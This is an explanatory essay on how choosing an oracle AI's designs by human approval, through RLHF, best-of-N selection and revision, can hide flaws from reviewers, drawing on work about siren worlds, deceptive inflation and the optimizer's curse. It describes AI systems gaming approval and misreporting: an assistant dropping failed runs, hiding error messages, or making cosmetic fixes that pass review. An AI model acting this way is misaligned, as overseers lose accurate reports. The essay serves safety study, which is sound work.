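# How selecting for human approval can hide flaws in designs from an oracle AI that has no stake in them

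## What a disinterested oracle is and how approval shapes its designs

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, is the best-known treatment of the idea. They worried that a system far more capable than humans could steer the future by goals its builders had got wrong, and that preventing this in general had proved harder than expected. Restricting such a system to answering questions seemed to keep much of its usefulness while removing much of the danger, but they found that even an oracle would pose considerable control problems.

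People might ask an oracle to design another AI. In a 2005 mailing-list message headed *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom argued that a wise asker could use an oracle to make later steps safer. Otherwise, presumably, the same people would build a powerful and unsafe AI directly, and it might be easier to persuade them to ask a few wise questions first than to build a friendly AI at the first attempt. Using an AI to design another is less hypothetical now that the leading AI companies are trying to have their current models design the next ones.

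Eliezer Yudkowsky was less hopeful. He pointed out in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that an oracle able to answer the question "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" must already contain a solution to the whole problem of building one. He also rejected the idea that a question-answerer needs no goals, because finding a good answer among all possible answers takes a powerful search, and the search has to be aimed at something. For designs, the obvious aim is a good design. If nobody can define that precisely, developers will fall back on what they can measure, usually whether competent people like the result.

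### The research assistant

Suppose a laboratory asks an oracle to specify an AI research assistant that will read papers, run experiments and report the results to staff. The specification covers the assistant's training data, its training objective, the tools it may use and how it keeps records. A small panel reads each proposed specification, tests what it can on prototypes and scores it. The laboratory then builds one of the proposals.

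The successor is the AI that the laboratory would build. Approval is the panel's verdict or score, which depends on what the members can read, test and understand. It is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the design's soundness, which the laboratory cares about but cannot measure directly.

A hidden flaw is a defect that the panel's process would not find. For example, the specification might contain a rule for condensing long experiment logs that drops failed runs once a log passes a certain length. If every test the panel runs is shorter than that, the assistant will seem to report carefully during review but will misreport its longest experiments afterwards. This can happen without anyone planning it. Whether a flaw is hidden depends on what the panel tests, so this one would no longer be hidden if a member thought to run a week-long test.

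An oracle has a stake if its objective depends on what happens after its design is built. For example, it might earn reward for every paper written by an AI assistant it designed, or want a successor it designed to share its goals. An oracle without a stake is disinterested. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use the word for a system whose training gives it no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. A disinterested oracle can still affect those outcomes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper from the same line of work, notes that even an oracle doing its honest best to be correct can change the world, because a forecast can alter the thing it forecasts.

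Most of the literature on oracles deals with systems that have a stake in their designs. A hostile oracle could plant a defect in the research assistant on purpose, and much work has gone into preventing this. Armstrong showed that a defect may occur even if the oracle is not hostile.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong's 2014 post *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* begins with a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil. People have confined it like an oracle, and they ask it to design possible future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about. They inspect the designs, and if they approve of a world, the plan makes it real. Armstrong assumes for simplicity that the plan works perfectly. The constraints force the AI to carry out all of these steps honestly, so it can choose only which worlds to present.

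The AI uses that freedom to build what Armstrong calls a siren world, one that looks irresistibly attractive but conceals hideous features. Crude methods might work if something like a sequence of coloured flashes could hijack a human mind. Armstrong finds a subtler version more plausible, and thinks he might fall for it himself. The world at first looks complicated, wrong and a little frightening, with a hint that there is more to it. When the inspector looks closer, he finds patterns that seem to confirm his half-formed ideas about the good life. Whenever he has a doubt, further study resolves it and gives him new evidence that the AI understands his values better than he does. The AI has hidden the suffering at a level of complexity no human will ever reach.

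This is possible because everything an inspector brings to the job is far simpler than a universe. Armstrong calls this the "inspection criteria", which include the inspector's values and preferences, how he looks around, which leads he follows up, the measures he uses to summarise what he sees, and any cunning plans he devises to find out what is really going on. The AI therefore has to satisfy only a limited list of demands, and can do as it likes with the rest of the universe.

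Armstrong then drops the evil AI from the argument, having used it to show that siren worlds are possible. Any siren world the AI could have designed is among the possible worlds, whether or not anybody designs it. People who search all possible worlds for the one that best meets their inspection criteria will eventually find such a world and, when they inspect it, mistake it for a good one.

Armstrong argues that a search for a world that seems good may not find a pleasant one, even if pleasant worlds far outnumber siren worlds. They should outnumber them, because a siren world has to contain both the horrors and the machinery that conceals them, while a pleasant world needs neither. But the search could instead find what he calls a marketing world, which scores highest on seeming good because every feature of it serves the impression it makes on an inspector. A marketing world need not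 hide any evil. A truly happy world is at a disadvantage because its people don't go about announcing their happiness in case somebody is watching. Armstrong compares two superintelligences, one looking after independent people who are happy and the other running a population of lifelike puppets. If an outside observer ranks the two worlds on a scale that both superintelligences know about, the one with the puppets wins because it can make them do whatever scores best.

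Armstrong presents this as a version of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A commenter on the post suggested that the statistical term "overfitting" would do just as well. The reply was that overfitting means fitting noise, while the problem here is fitting the wrong thing, an inspector's approval instead of a good world.

A specification for a research assistant is much smaller than a universe, and a determined panel might read every word of it. But the panel cannot check everything the assistant will do in response to every request, so the mismatch Armstrong describes reappears between the panel's tests and the assistant's behaviour. His argument may apply less strongly here, however, because his search covers everything possible, while an oracle proposes the sort of designs it has learned to write, most of which will presumably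 resemble ordinary engineering. How far the argument applies depends on how hard the laboratory searches.

### Why another filter does not change the problem

Armstrong argues that inspecting more thoroughly does not solve the problem, because the inspection criteria already include every method of inspection and a new method only makes the list longer. Suppose people rank worlds by a summary score, run a deeper automated check, and then have a person glance at the winner to make sure nothing silly has happened. The search then selects worlds that, in his words, "pass the summary, pass automated checking, seduce the inspector".

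Suppose a laboratory has a panel read an oracle's designs and choose one, then adds an automated test suite and an outside auditor. The winning design is now the one that reads best, passes the suite and satisfies the auditor. Each check may be well worth adding, since designs that fail the suite drop out and some of them would have been dangerous. But the laboratory is still selecting for approval, only from a wider set of approvers. Only criteria that coincided with soundness would avoid this problem, and a laboratory that had them would not need approval as a proxy.

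### Training the oracle on approval

Approval can act on designs when developers train the oracle, when the panel chooses among its answers, and when the oracle revises a draft after comments. The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's outputs; developers often fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings; and an algorithm then adjusts the first model's parameters so that it produces outputs with higher predicted ratings. LawZero, the research organisation behind Bengio's current work, observes in *The Case for Scientist AI* that developers build today's models to be assistants and, because an ideal assistant should aim to please, train them to please.

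Most methods of training a model on human approval try to maximize the expected score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the original model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives this objective and its exact solution. The new probability of each design is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the design's score, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

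Suppose that, before training, the oracle is equally likely to write either of two specifications. If the panel scores one of them two points higher and β is 1, that formula makes the oracle e², or about 7.4, times as likely to write the higher-scoring one after training. A smaller β makes the ratio larger. Soundness affects the calculation only through the score, and the successor doesn't appear in it. If the panel gives its scores before anybody builds anything, the oracle's reward is already complete and the formula still applies.

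### Choosing the best of N

A laboratory can also leave the oracle's parameters unchanged and choose among its answers. It asks for N specifications, the panel scores them, and the laboratory keeps the highest-scoring one. Engineers call this best-of-N sampling and use it widely because it is simple and works well. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared it with reinforcement learning as ways of optimising against the same imperfect proxy for human preferences.

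How strongly such a choice selects among designs can be measured in bits, using a method Yudkowsky proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The method ranks all possible outcomes by preference, finds the fraction that rank at least as high as the one obtained, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the inverse of that fraction. An outcome in the top half scores at least one bit, and one in the top quarter at least two. Choosing one design from 1,024 applies 10 bits of selection, and each further bit requires twice as many candidates.

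For best-of-N, log₂ N is a ceiling because the panel can only pick a design that the oracle has drafted, so no design can become more than N times as likely to emerge as it was in a single draft. If the log-condensing flaw appears in one specification per million, a panel choosing from 1,024 will pick a flawed one at most about once in a thousand choices, however strongly the flaw appeals to them. If the flaw appears in one specification per hundred, the ceiling offers no protection.

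The typical selection pressure is lower than the maximum. Beirami and colleagues prove that the average shift away from the oracle's original distribution is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, in units based on natural logarithms. For 1,024 candidates this is 5.9, or about 8.6 bits. The shift can be much smaller. In their simplest example, there are two equally likely answers, one of which the scorer prefers, and the shift never exceeds one bit, however many answers the scorer sees. The same limit applies to a panel that gives only a pass or a fail and passes half of what it reads, so showing it a thousand drafts instead of ten adds almost no selection. The panels that apply the most selection are those that draw fine distinctions among designs they already consider good.

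Yudkowsky's measure ranks designs by the preferences of whoever is choosing, so ten bits of selection by the panel select for the panel's approval. How many of those bits also select for soundness depends on how strongly approval and soundness are correlated among the top-ranked designs, which cannot be determined from the number of bits.

### Revising after comments

In real reviews, the panel usually does more than score a design. It sends back comments, and the oracle revises the design until the panel has no more objections.

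Suppose a reviewer writes that she cannot tell how the assistant will treat failed experiments. The oracle could change the rule for condensing logs, or it could leave the rule as it was and add a clear, reassuring paragraph about failed experiments. Either may satisfy her. A disinterested oracle has no reason to favour the cosmetic repair, but it has no special reason to avoid it either, and the process ends once there are no more remarks to address.

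Revision can also apply strong selection even when the panel reads few drafts. If the oracle offers two rewrites each round and the panel keeps the one it prefers, each choice applies at most one bit of selection. Ten rounds apply up to ten bits, as much as choosing among 1,024 designs, though the panel reads only twenty drafts. Written comments may apply even more selection, since a paragraph of criticism gives the oracle far more information than a choice between two drafts.

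An experiment with essays shows that this can go wrong without any retraining. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite each of 23 human-written college application essays five times. A second copy of the model acted as judge, scoring every draft from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggesting improvements. Human annotators with a background in the humanities, three per draft, then graded the drafts by the same rubric without seeing the exchange that produced them.

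With GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, the judge's scores rose well above the human annotators' scores, and by the last round the annotators thought the essays were getting worse. The human scores kept rising with the judge's on only one of the four rubric items, grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, they levelled off after one revision or declined.

Pan and colleagues also tried the same judge with no record of the earlier rounds, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between judge and human scores became insignificant when writer and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, and it widened when both saw more of the same history. The inflated scores seem to have come more from the shared conversation than from a fixed flaw in the model's judgment. The effect was milder with the stronger GPT-4. Its scores as judge were still too high, but human scores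 were rising by the later rounds.

This evidence is a limited guide to how people would judge an oracle's designs. Both models are now old, and the same model was both writer and judge, so the two roles probably shared blind spots. A human panel and an oracle would share fewer. But a reviewer who has spent eight rounds on the same specification, and has seen the oracle answer each of her objections, looks more like the judge that saw the history than the one that didn't.

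### What removing the stake leaves in place

The oracle doesn't need to care what happens to its design in any of these processes. This is clearest in best-of-N, where the selection happens entirely outside the oracle. Even a machine with no goals that shuffled paragraphs at random would be subject to the same selection. Proposals for disinterested oracles are therefore worth checking for how they deal with approval, as well as how they deal with the oracle's stake in the outcome.

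Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe one of the neatest designs, the counterfactual oracle. Most of the time, the operators shut it down with zero reward before anybody reads its answer. In occasional, randomly chosen episodes, they permanently hide the answer from everyone, and an automated system scores it. The oracle can earn reward only in those hidden episodes, when nobody reads the answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. This works well for quantities that somebody will eventually measure. In a toy experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, and its error in the hidden episodes fell to zero.

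A specification for a research assistant is harder for the automated system to score. The system could imitate the panel's verdict, but then approval would again be the training signal. It could instead have the assistant built and test how it performs, but then the oracle would have a stake, because its reward would depend on what the assistant does. Testing it would also mean running an assistant whose design no human had read. Armstrong and O'Rourke state that the quality of the answers people read is limited by how well the unread answers are scored.

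Their other proposal, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. When success is hard to define, they suggest comparing the oracle's choice with a random one from the list, and they note that the assessment "can be entirely subjective". If people subjectively assess a shortlist of specifications before anything is built, they are judging the designs by whether they approve of them.

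Bengio and colleagues go further, and their proposal closes one of the three openings. They would train a predictor to estimate how probable statements are, given a fixed body of data, and they forbid any training signal based on the effects of its answers. They name learning from human feedback as one of the sources of unintended goals, because it rewards outputs for their effect on the evaluators. An oracle built to this standard would never have been trained on the panel's approval. That protection comes from the ban on such signals, which is a stricter condition than having no stake in the successor. An oracle trained on verdicts delivered before construction would violate the ban even though it has no stake in the successor.

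With such a predictor, the laboratory could also bypass the panel and ask directly how likely a given specification is to be sound. This is probably the best available answer to the worry that selecting for approval hides flaws, but it depends on how good the estimate is. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an honest predictor can be mistaken when data or computing power run short, and that eliciting all of a model's knowledge remains partly unsolved. Their safety guarantee excludes harm from honest mistakes and does not cover agentic systems that others build on top of the predictor. If a laboratory used the predictor to draft 1,024 specifications and let its panel pick the winner, it would be applying up to ten bits of selection for approval, even if the predictor were perfectly honest.

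## Which flaws survive review, and when review makes them more common

When a panel chooses among an oracle's proposals, it may reject the designs whose flaws it can see. The flaws that remain are then hidden, but no more common than before. Or the panel may prefer designs that contain a hidden flaw, because the flaw makes them look better on the points it can judge. Hidden flaws are then more common among the approved designs than among the drafts.

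### Filtering out visible flaws

Suppose the oracle drafts 100 specifications for the research assistant. Half have a visible flaw, meaning one the panel is sure to find, and 20% have a hidden flaw, whether or not they also have a visible one. If the two kinds of flaw are independent, 40 drafts have only a visible flaw, 10 have only a hidden one, 10 have both, and 40 are sound. The panel rejects the 50 with visible flaws and approves the other 50, of which 40 are sound and 10 have a hidden flaw. The panel has therefore cut the share of flawed designs from 60% to 20%.

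The review did not make hidden flaws more common, even though every remaining flaw is hidden. Before the review, 20 drafts in 100 had a hidden flaw, and afterwards 10 in 50 do. The panel can't tell from its own results how large that share is, because it would find nothing wrong with the remaining designs whether 2% or 60% of them had hidden flaws.

The calculation depends on visible and hidden flaws being independent. They may well occur together, since an oracle that drafts carelessly is probably careless throughout. Suppose hidden flaws occur in 30% of the visibly flawed drafts and in 10% of the others. The overall rate is still 20%, but filtering out the visibly flawed drafts now cuts it to 10%. If the two rates are reversed, filtering raises it to 30%. So the effect of review on hidden flaws depends on whether they are more common in designs that look bad or in designs that look good.

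Revision is riskier than rejection because it can hide a flaw without fixing it. Suppose the panel sends the 50 visibly flawed drafts back, and the oracle repairs 40 of them properly but in the other 10 only rewrites the passage that drew the complaint. Those 10 flaws are now hidden. If the cosmetic repairs fall at random, two of the 10 drafts already had a hidden flaw, so the number of drafts with one rises from 20 in 100 to 28.

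### Shortcuts that make a design look better

The rule that drops failed runs from very long logs is neutral in review because the panel's tests never trigger it. A rule telling the assistant to leave failed runs out of every report would improve a specification's chances of approval. The reports would be shorter and their results would agree with each other more often, and a panel that reads only the reports would like both. A hidden flaw that makes a design easier to approve is a shortcut.

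Suppose 20% of the oracle's drafts use the shortcut, and the panel requires that a reader be able to follow the assistant's reports in ten minutes. Drafts with the shortcut meet the requirement 90% of the time, and drafts without it 40% of the time. Of 1,000 drafts, 180 of the 200 with the shortcut pass, and so do 320 of the 800 without it. The shortcut is therefore in 36% of the drafts that pass, up from 20% before review.

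Suppose the panel adds two more requirements of the same kind: that repeated trials lead to consistent conclusions, and that the reports leave few loose ends. If the three requirements are independent, about 146 drafts with the shortcut pass all of them, against about 51 without it, so the shortcut's share is 74%. The panel has rejected more than a quarter of the drafts with the shortcut but almost all of the others, and the laboratory will build one of the drafts that are left.

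The odds that a draft uses the shortcut start at 1 to 4. Each requirement multiplies them by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, if passing one requirement doesn't change a draft's chance of passing the others, among both ordinary and shortcut drafts. If instead the same 40% of ordinary drafts and the same 90% of shortcut drafts pass every requirement, the requirements after the first remove nothing, and the share of drafts using the shortcut stays at 36%.

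### How often reviewers must catch the shortcut

So far the panel never notices the shortcut. Let d be the chance, at each requirement, that it does notice and rejects the design. A draft with the shortcut then passes a requirement with probability 0.9(1 − d), and a draft without it still passes with probability 0.4. The shortcut's share grows as long as

0.9(1 − d) > 0.4,

which means as long as d is below 5/9, or about 56%. The starting share of 20% doesn't appear in the condition. A panel that catches the shortcut at half of its opportunities is still making it more common, though slowly.

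| Chance of catching the shortcut at each requirement | Share after one requirement | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 56% | 74% |
| 30% | 28% | 38% | 49% |
| 60% | 18% | 17% | 15% |
| 80% | 10% | 5% | 2% |

If the panel looks for shortcuts only in a final audit after all three requirements, the odds that a design uses a shortcut will have grown by a factor of 2.25 cubed, about 11.4. The audit must then catch about 91% of the shortcut designs to bring their share back to 20%. If the panel checks at each requirement instead, it must catch about 56% of them each time to keep the share from growing. That rises to 60% if reviewers also reject 10% of ordinary designs at each requirement because they wrongly suspect a shortcut.

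To keep review from making shortcuts more common, the panel must catch at least one minus the ratio of the ordinary pass rate to the pass rate of uncaught shortcuts. If ordinary drafts pass 85% of the time and uncaught shortcuts pass 90%, catching 6% of shortcuts is enough. If ordinary drafts pass only 10% of the time, the panel must catch 89%. The panel therefore needs to be most vigilant about requirements that honest designs seldom meet. If it raises its standards without getting better at detecting shortcuts, they will tend to make up a larger share of the designs it approves.

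The pass rates in this example are invented. Work in economics and AI theory gives reasons to expect a similar gap, under conditions that may or may not hold for an oracle.

### Paying for the part of the job that can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Its opening example is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to drill the basic skills on the test.

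In a second example, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The contractor divides his attention between punctuality and these unmeasured qualities, and how burdensome he finds the work depends only on the total. He doesn't mind doing a certain amount of work without any incentive. The job is worth nothing if he completely neglects the unmeasured part. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, among contracts whose pay is a straight-line function of measured performance, the best is a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality.

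If the contractor gets any bonus for finishing on time, however small, he puts all his attention into that and the job is worthless. A penalty for finishing on time makes him ignore punctuality and do less work overall. With a fixed fee, he has no reason to prefer one use of his attention to another, so he is content to divide it as the homeowner asks. This holds even if he is indifferent to financial risk.

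The result is so extreme because attention to one task is a perfect substitute for attention to the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out the less extreme case of the teacher. There, the best bonus for the measured task depends on the value of doing a little more of it, minus the value of the unmeasured work this displaces. If teaching basic skills crowds out higher-order thinking, the bonus should be small, and sometimes negative. If teaching one makes the other easier to teach, the bonus should be larger than it would otherwise be.

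The model does not apply directly to an oracle, which has no wages and doesn't get tired. But training on approval acts much like a bonus, and a design can also have limited resources to divide. For example, the assistant may have a fixed computing budget to split between polishing reports and checking results. A panel that scores only the reports favors designs that spend more of the budget on polish, like a client who pays a bonus only for punctuality. Not training the oracle on approval would be the equivalent of paying a fixed fee. That would work only if the oracle already wrote decent designs, just as the contractor in the model already does some honest work without a bonus.

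### Leaving something out of the objective

The worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has an interest of his own. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) instead describes a machine whose only aim is the incomplete objective that people give it.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L quantities that a person cares about, and more of each is always better. A resource constraint keeps them from all rising together without limit. The person can include only J of the quantities, fewer than L, in the machine's objective. Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every quantity missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could score higher by lowering an omitted quantity a little and using the freed resources to raise one in the objective.

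Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100, and none can fall below zero. The best state sets each to 5, for a total of 20. If the designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, the system raises those two to about 7.1 each and drives the other two to zero. The score in the objective rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total that the designers care about falls from 20 to 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated gradual optimisation from a starting point with high diversity and well-being, the total first rose, then levelled off and fell. For every pair of quantities the designers might have chosen, the outcome was eventually worse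 than the starting point.

That loss is limited because the omitted quantities cannot fall below zero. A second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit, which is roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, then for any outcome, however bad, optimising an incomplete objective eventually leads to one at least as bad, provided that an omitted quantity has enough room to fall. If it fails, the loss stays limited for at least one incomplete objective. When the condition holds, it is typically because of diminishing returns. Each further gain in a mentioned quantity is then worth less, while the sacrifice it requires does more harm.

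Both theorems assume an optimiser that continues until no further gain is possible, and a laboratory that picks the best of 1,024 drafts stops far short of that. They also assume that resources are scarce enough for every gain to require giving something up. Many improvements to a specification require no such sacrifice, at least in the early drafts, which fits the simulated curve's rise before it falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also remark that driving an omitted quantity to its minimum is not necessarily a bad outcome.

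They offer two remedies. The first is for the machine to hold all the omitted quantities fixed, so that gains in the objective are real gains. The second is for people to keep changing the objective, each time including the quantities that matter most at that moment. If the steps are small and the machine wastes nothing, this guarantees improvement until the most important quantities all matter equally. But the second remedy assumes a person who sees the whole state of the world at every step, including the quantities that the objective leaves out. She cannot write everything down, but she notices when something has gone wrong. A panel that fails to notice a hidden flaw has no reason to change its criteria.

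### Reviewers who see only part of the behaviour

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when the people giving feedback see only some of what the system does. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and the user reads a log of the results. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. When the log doesn't mention a package, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. If the user tends to assume the assistant skipped it, training on the user's preferences teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

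In the general model, every course of behaviour has a true value and an apparent value, which is the value the reviewer would expect given what she can see and what she believes about the rest. An overestimation error is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, and an underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF, with unlimited comparisons, ends up maximising apparent value. They compare the resulting system with an ideal one that maximises true value. If the RLHF system has lower true value than the ideal system, and the ideal system has lower apparent value than the RLHF system, then the RLHF system must have at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, it looks better than the ideal system and reviewers overestimate it more. In overjustification, it is worse than the ideal system but reviewers underestimate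 it less, because it spends effort on showing its work.

The RLHF system has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the ideal system, so the gap between apparent and true value must be wider for the RLHF system. That gap equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation, so the RLHF system must have a higher average overestimation, a lower average underestimation, or both.

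The same reasoning applies to a panel choosing among finished drafts. If the panel chooses a draft that looks better than the best one, the chosen draft has a larger gap between how good it looks and how good it is. For the research assistant, deceptive inflation would be the rule that leaves out failed runs. Overjustification would be a rule that makes the assistant document every step at such length that it has little time left for research.

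A system can be deceptive under this definition without planning to deceive. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that he and his colleagues deliberately chose a definition that makes no claims about an agent's mental processes. It covers any system that learns by trial and error to do things that make people's beliefs less accurate and raise its score. Emmons compared deceptive inflation to a child who has to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the couch. Unlike the child, a system that has tried many behaviours and kept the ones that earned approval need not know what it is doing.

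The theorem assumes that the same behaviour always produces the same observations, and that the training algorithm treats reviewers as if they had seen everything. It also assumes that reviewers choose between two options with probabilities that depend on the difference in apparent value, which Lang and colleagues consider an optimistic picture of real people. The system can affect what reviewers see only by changing the state of the world, so the model leaves out a system that simply tells them a falsehood. The theorem does not quantify how large the faults will be, and it does not cover cases where the best-looking behaviour is also the best.

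As with the break-even, the reviewers' suspicion matters. In Lang and colleagues' toy experiments, the assistant stopped hiding errors once the user was likely enough to read an empty log as a hidden failure, exactly at the threshold they had calculated. But in a companion example, a user who is too suspicious of empty logs teaches the assistant to produce long logs that the user doesn't want.

A more promising fix is to give the training algorithm an accurate model of what reviewers can see. This produced the ideal behaviour in three of four toy cases where ordinary RLHF went wrong. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so no amount of feedback can reveal how much the user would mind it. The method also requires knowing what each reviewer believes about things she can't see, which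 a laboratory will seldom know.

### How many errors reviewers find

The chance of detecting a flaw therefore matters, and medical journals have measured something close to it. Their editors plant errors in a manuscript, send it to reviewers and count how many the reviewers report.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers, either in person or with a self-taught package, made little difference. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded only that it may slightly improve the detection of errors.

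Smith (2006), a former editor of the BMJ, reported in *Peer review* that no reviewer in the journal's studies ever found all the errors, and that some found none. The editors of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* got similar results in 1994, when they sent 203 reviewers a made-up trial of a migraine drug with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors.

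A single reviewer who catches around 30% of flaws falls well short of the 56% that the shortcut example requires, but a panel of three could exceed it. If each member independently had a 29% chance of catching a given flaw, the panel would catch it 64% of the time. Real reviewers are less independent, because some errors are easier to see than others. In the BMJ study, biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments, was the error that reviewers caught most often on all three papers, and more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it. Schroter and colleagues warn that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors that concern the context of a study, and adding reviewers who all look for the same things will not help much with those.

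In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a recent survey of experiments on peer review, Boudreau argues that these studies underestimate reviewers because they count only the errors reviewers wrote down, which may be fewer than the errors they noticed. A referee who has found three fatal mistakes has little reason to list a fourth. In the migraine study, only 15 of the 203 reviewers recommended accepting the paper, so a real journal would almost certainly have rejected it. Boudreau concludes that peer review is fairly reliable at screening out unacceptable work and much less reliable at ranking good work. This suggests that a panel would be better at removing bad specifications than at picking the best of a strong field, which is what best-of-N requires.

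Planted errors are also limited to those somebody knew how to describe. Flaws that nobody has thought of are presumably harder to find.

In the most relevant experiment for shortcuts, reviewers saw the same errors in a more or a less attractive paper. Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues wrote two versions of a clinical trial report that differed only in the main finding, which was a positive result in one and no difference in the other. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), reports that 210 reviewers from two orthopaedic journals took part. Science News' *Journal bias* reports that both versions contained the same five subtle errors. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one, according to the abstract quoted in Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer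 review of journal submissions*. They also scored the positive version's methods section higher, 8.24 against 7.53, although the two sections were identical.

This means that d, the reviewers' chance of catching a shortcut, probably depends on how much advantage the shortcut brings, though the break-even calculation treated the two as separate. In Emerson's experiment, each reviewer caught about 8% of the errors in the positive version of the paper and 17% in the other version. At those rates, it takes ten independent reviewers to catch more than 56% of the errors in the positive version, but only five in the other. The exact numbers shouldn't carry over, because an attractive result is different from a tidy report and orthopaedic referees are different from a panel of AI researchers. But a shortcut that makes a specification look good may also make its reviewers less inclined to look for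 the shortcut.

### Careless methods that spread without cheating

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 scientific laboratories over generations of this kind of approval, assuming that nobody cheats. Each laboratory has a power, which is its chance of detecting a true effect, and puts some level of effort into avoiding false positives. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. Occasionally an old laboratory closes, and a successful one founds a new laboratory that inherits its methods with small random changes.

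With power held constant, effort fell steadily and false discoveries rose. In the model, a laboratory starts with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and one in ten of the hypotheses it tests is true. About 12.5% of its tests give a positive result, and 36% of those results are false. At the lowest possible effort, the false-positive rate is 67%, so 68% of tests give a positive result and 88% of those results are false. Because the laboratory also works faster, it publishes almost nine times as many papers.

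Smaldino and McElreath then tried replication, in which laboratories repeat each other's published studies, under very favourable conditions. Journals published every replication, and a laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing. Effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications.

To find out why, they compared careful and careless laboratories in a simpler version of the model with no inheritance. With enough replication, the careful laboratories did better on average, but some careless ones escaped detection by luck and got the highest scores. Since success in the model goes to the top performers, the average hardly mattered. A laboratory that keeps the best of 1,024 specifications is also choosing from the top, so a specification that takes a shortcut may still come first even if shortcuts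 are caught often enough to do worse on average. This is a separate problem from the optimizer's curse, the tendency of a top-rated option to fall short of its rating.

For evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so studies would miss about three in four such effects. Power showed no sign of improving, although methodologists had been complaining about it since 1962. They call this evidence persuasive but not conclusive, because low power is consistent both with the selection they describe and with researchers knowingly responding to their incentives. They expect that both contribute. They did not systematically test how the simulation responds to other settings, but they believe their interpretation holds as long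 as negative results are harder to publish or lower effort raises output.

Selection of this sort needs variation among methods, consequences for their survival, and inheritance. An oracle's drafts vary, and the panel's verdicts determine which ones survive. Inheritance depends on what the laboratory does with the approved designs. If it asks the same unchanged oracle for fresh drafts each time, a shortcut's frequency starts again at 20% with every request. If it trains the oracle on the approved designs, and the oracle learns to write drafts like them, the shortcut's frequency could start the second round at 74%.

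## Why the best-rated design is rated too highly

Even if the panel favours no particular kind of design, and its overestimates and underestimates cancel out over many specifications, the laboratory should expect the design it builds to be worse than its score suggests. This is because it builds the specification with the highest score, and the highest score is usually partly due to an error in the design's favour.

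### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, named this effect and worked out how large it can be. They were writing for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average, the recommended option will on average be worth less than its estimate.

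Their simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum quotes in its entry *Optimizer’s curse*, has three options, each worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

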